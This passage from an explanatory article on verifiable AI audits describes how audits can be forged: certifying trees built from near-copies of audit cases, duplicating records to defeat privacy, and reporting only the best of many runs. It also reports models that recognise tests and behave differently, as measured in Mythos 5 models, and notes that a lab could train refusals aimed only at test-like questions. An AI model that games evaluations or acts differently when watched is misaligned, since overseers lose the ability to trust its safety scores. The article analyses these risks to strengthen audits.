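2. It surrounds each one with near copies. For every feature there is one copy with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value, all marked "deny".
3. It trains a tree on this data in the normal way, until every branch ends in claims with the same decision.

Suppose the audit data contain a valid claim for $3,000 from a 40-year-old. The near copies are claims for $3,000 from people aged 39 and 41, and claims for $2,999 and $3,001 from 40-year-olds. The tree learns to approve only claims inside that tiny box. Luck and colleagues prove that the tree approves nothing outside such boxes, so it is right about every audit claim and turns down almost every other claim.

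A proof of correct training doesn't help, because the insurer did train the tree correctly. A statistical comparison of the training data with the audit data doesn't help either. The insurer can always pass Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of averages, by adding more copies of the audit claims. In the experiments, neither this test nor one for differences in spread caught any forged dataset.

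For fairness audits, the forger gives the audit cases random decisions, so that men and women do equally well, and makes all other decisions by sex. These are some of the results:

| What the audit measured | On the audit data | On new data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, strongest attack | over 99% | under 30% |
| Difference in approval rates between the sexes | close to 0 | close to 1 |
| Accuracy of a neural network | 88.8% | 69.8% |

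The neural network is the closest of these to a language model, but Luck and colleagues call that result preliminary. A lab that knew the 500 questions in the example audit could more simply fine-tune its model to refuse them and leave everything else unchanged.

The attack on privacy needs no audit data. Differentially private training adds enough noise to hide the influence of any one record. If the company enters several copies of one person's record, the noise is too small to hide that person, yet the proof of correct training still passes.

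Luck and colleagues examined nine published systems and found six at least partly vulnerable:

- Confidential-PROFITT, P2NIA and Confidential-DPproof are open to forgery because the company supplies the data on which the certificate rests.
- zkCNN, ezDPS and an earlier protocol for decision trees are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, as the papers that introduced them suggest.
- FairProof and OATH resist the attack because they also check answers to real customers. A system by Kang and others resists it because the company has to commit to its model before it sees the test.

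The proposed fix requires that last order and has the auditor draw fresh test cases at random after the commitment. With n cases and a margin of δ, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by δ or more is at most 2e^(-2nδ²). For 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, that chance is below one in a thousand.

The example audit has 500 questions, for which the same formula gives a margin of 8.7 points. An exact calculation gives a smaller margin. With 480 refusals out of 500, the true refusal rate is almost certainly above 92%. Even so, the auditor can limit the risk of a forged computation to 2^-40 and still be unsure of the score by several points. The formula requires about 35,500 questions to limit the risk of a two-point error to 2^-40.

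Like any proof by the lab, the repair reveals the test to the lab, so the test can't be reused. Luck and colleagues suggest three ways around this: collecting fresh data for every audit, auditing continuously on customers' data, or hiding the test from the lab with secure computation, which is what garbled circuits would do. They have only a partial idea for privacy, which is to have each person sign their own record so that duplicates can be spotted.

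### Runs that the lab doesn't report

Fresh questions stop a lab from preparing, but it might still run the check more than once. Suppose the pass mark is 475 refusals out of 500, and the model refuses each question with a probability of 94%. It should fail, since it would average 470 refusals, but it will pass by luck in about one run out of five. If the lab does ten runs with different random seeds, it has an 89% chance of at least one pass. Each run can have a valid proof, so the lab can publish only the best one. It might also leave out unfavorable transcripts and blame a technical fault.

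A public register would limit this:

1. Before the test, the lab records its commitment, the agreed f, the number of questions, and the rules for scoring and for choosing the seed.
2. The auditor then draws the questions from a large secret pool.
3. The lab gets one run and a deadline. A missing transcript counts as a wrong answer, and a missing proof as a failed audit.
4. The register shows every attempt, including the failures.

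Rehearsing in private on other questions then does little harm. If the lab tries ten variants on old questions and registers the best, that variant gets no unfair advantage on new ones. If it registers all ten, the auditor can see this and raise the pass mark to allow for luck. A deposit can discourage a lab from dropping out. In the system by Kang and others, both sides pay one, and a company that fails or refuses to prove the promised accuracy loses its share.

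Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, proposes a more complete record. Each deployed version of a model would include a hash in its name, so that customers would notice an unannounced change. The lab would run its published safety tests inside an enclave, which would keep tamper-proof records of the complete transcripts and input hashes. The lab would also place a copy of the deployed system in escrow and agree in advance on when to release it, for instance once public models had overtaken it on every risk that the tests track. After the release, anyone could repeat the tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs would substitute for the missing weights.

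The recording guarantees that the transcripts of one run are complete. It doesn't show that the lab made no other runs outside the enclave, so the register is still necessary. Escrow is more powerful, because outsiders could eventually ask the model any question, including ones no auditor had thought of. But it would mean giving up the weights, which a lab may object to even for an old model. The evidence would also arrive too late to prevent harm, though the prospect of exposure might keep a lab honest.

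### Weak tests and models that recognise a test

The cryptography doesn't verify that the test is a good one. If all 500 questions are blunt requests for bomb recipes, a model that refuses every one may still help someone who asks more cleverly. The auditor can look for this weakness by giving the same test to a model it knows to be unsafe. If that model also passes, the test is too easy.

A test can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. *System Card* reports significant rates of this evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model doesn't always put into words. Anthropic also measured evaluation awareness in a later model, Mythos 5.2, by examining its internal activity during simulated conversations. Awareness of a test appeared to influence something the model chose to do in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger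 cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

If a model refuses a question only because the question resembles a test, the refusal is still the correctly computed output of f(W, x), so every check passes. A lab could deliberately train this behaviour into the model before committing to the weights.

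Two kinds of evidence would help. The auditor can write questions that closely resemble real customers' requests, then compare the refusal rate with the rate in ordinary use. The auditor can also repeat the run while suppressing the model's awareness of the test, as Anthropic has tried on Mythos 5 by inhibiting the internal patterns that represent that awareness. In a verified audit, the two sides could agree on a second function f′, identical to f except for that intervention, and check both runs against the same commitment. A large difference between the scores would be a warning that awareness of the test affected the results. But finding the right patterns requires access to the model's internals, which an enclave can give and a proof about answers can't.

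### What the answers reveal about the weights

The remaining gap is a risk to the lab. Secure computation doesn't hide what the output reveals about the weights, as we saw with the two-weight neuron. How much the output reveals depends on what f returns.

Logits, the model's scores for each token, are especially revealing. Suppose a model's last layer scores three tokens by multiplying a single number h by the weights 1, 2 and 4. If a question makes h equal to 3, the scores are 3, 6 and 12, and anyone who sees them can work out that the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4.

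The same method works on a real model but needs more lists of logits. If the last layer receives 5,000 numbers and scores 262,000 tokens, about 5,000 lists are enough to reveal its width and, up to an unknown mixing of the columns, its 1.3 billion weights. An audit that returned logits for 500,000 tokens would supply far more than that. Only about 0.3% of the example model would leak, but a lab would be unlikely to accept even that. Cai and colleagues recount that several providers removed or restricted a feature of their interfaces after researchers used it to reconstruct full logits. They also note that an auditor could use the leak as a fingerprint to check which model an interface is serving.

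Plain text reveals much less, though labs still worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Fable has classifiers that look for it. The 500 answers from one audit would add almost nothing to what a competitor could collect as a customer. But if an audit tests the weights without their classifiers, the auditor may receive dangerous answers that no customer could get.

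The remedy is to make f return as little as possible. A score from 0 to 500 takes 9 bits, while a pass or fail for each of the 500 questions takes 500 bits. The auditor then has to trust the grading inside f and can't read the answers for signs of a problem, so it may prefer to see a few randomly chosen answers in full.

If the auditor reuses a secret test, the scores also leak information about it to the lab. A lab that learns its score after every audit can make small changes to the model and keep the ones that raise the score, gradually fitting the model to questions the lab has never seen. The auditor can slow this by rounding the scores, limiting the number of audits per test, and replacing some of the questions each time.
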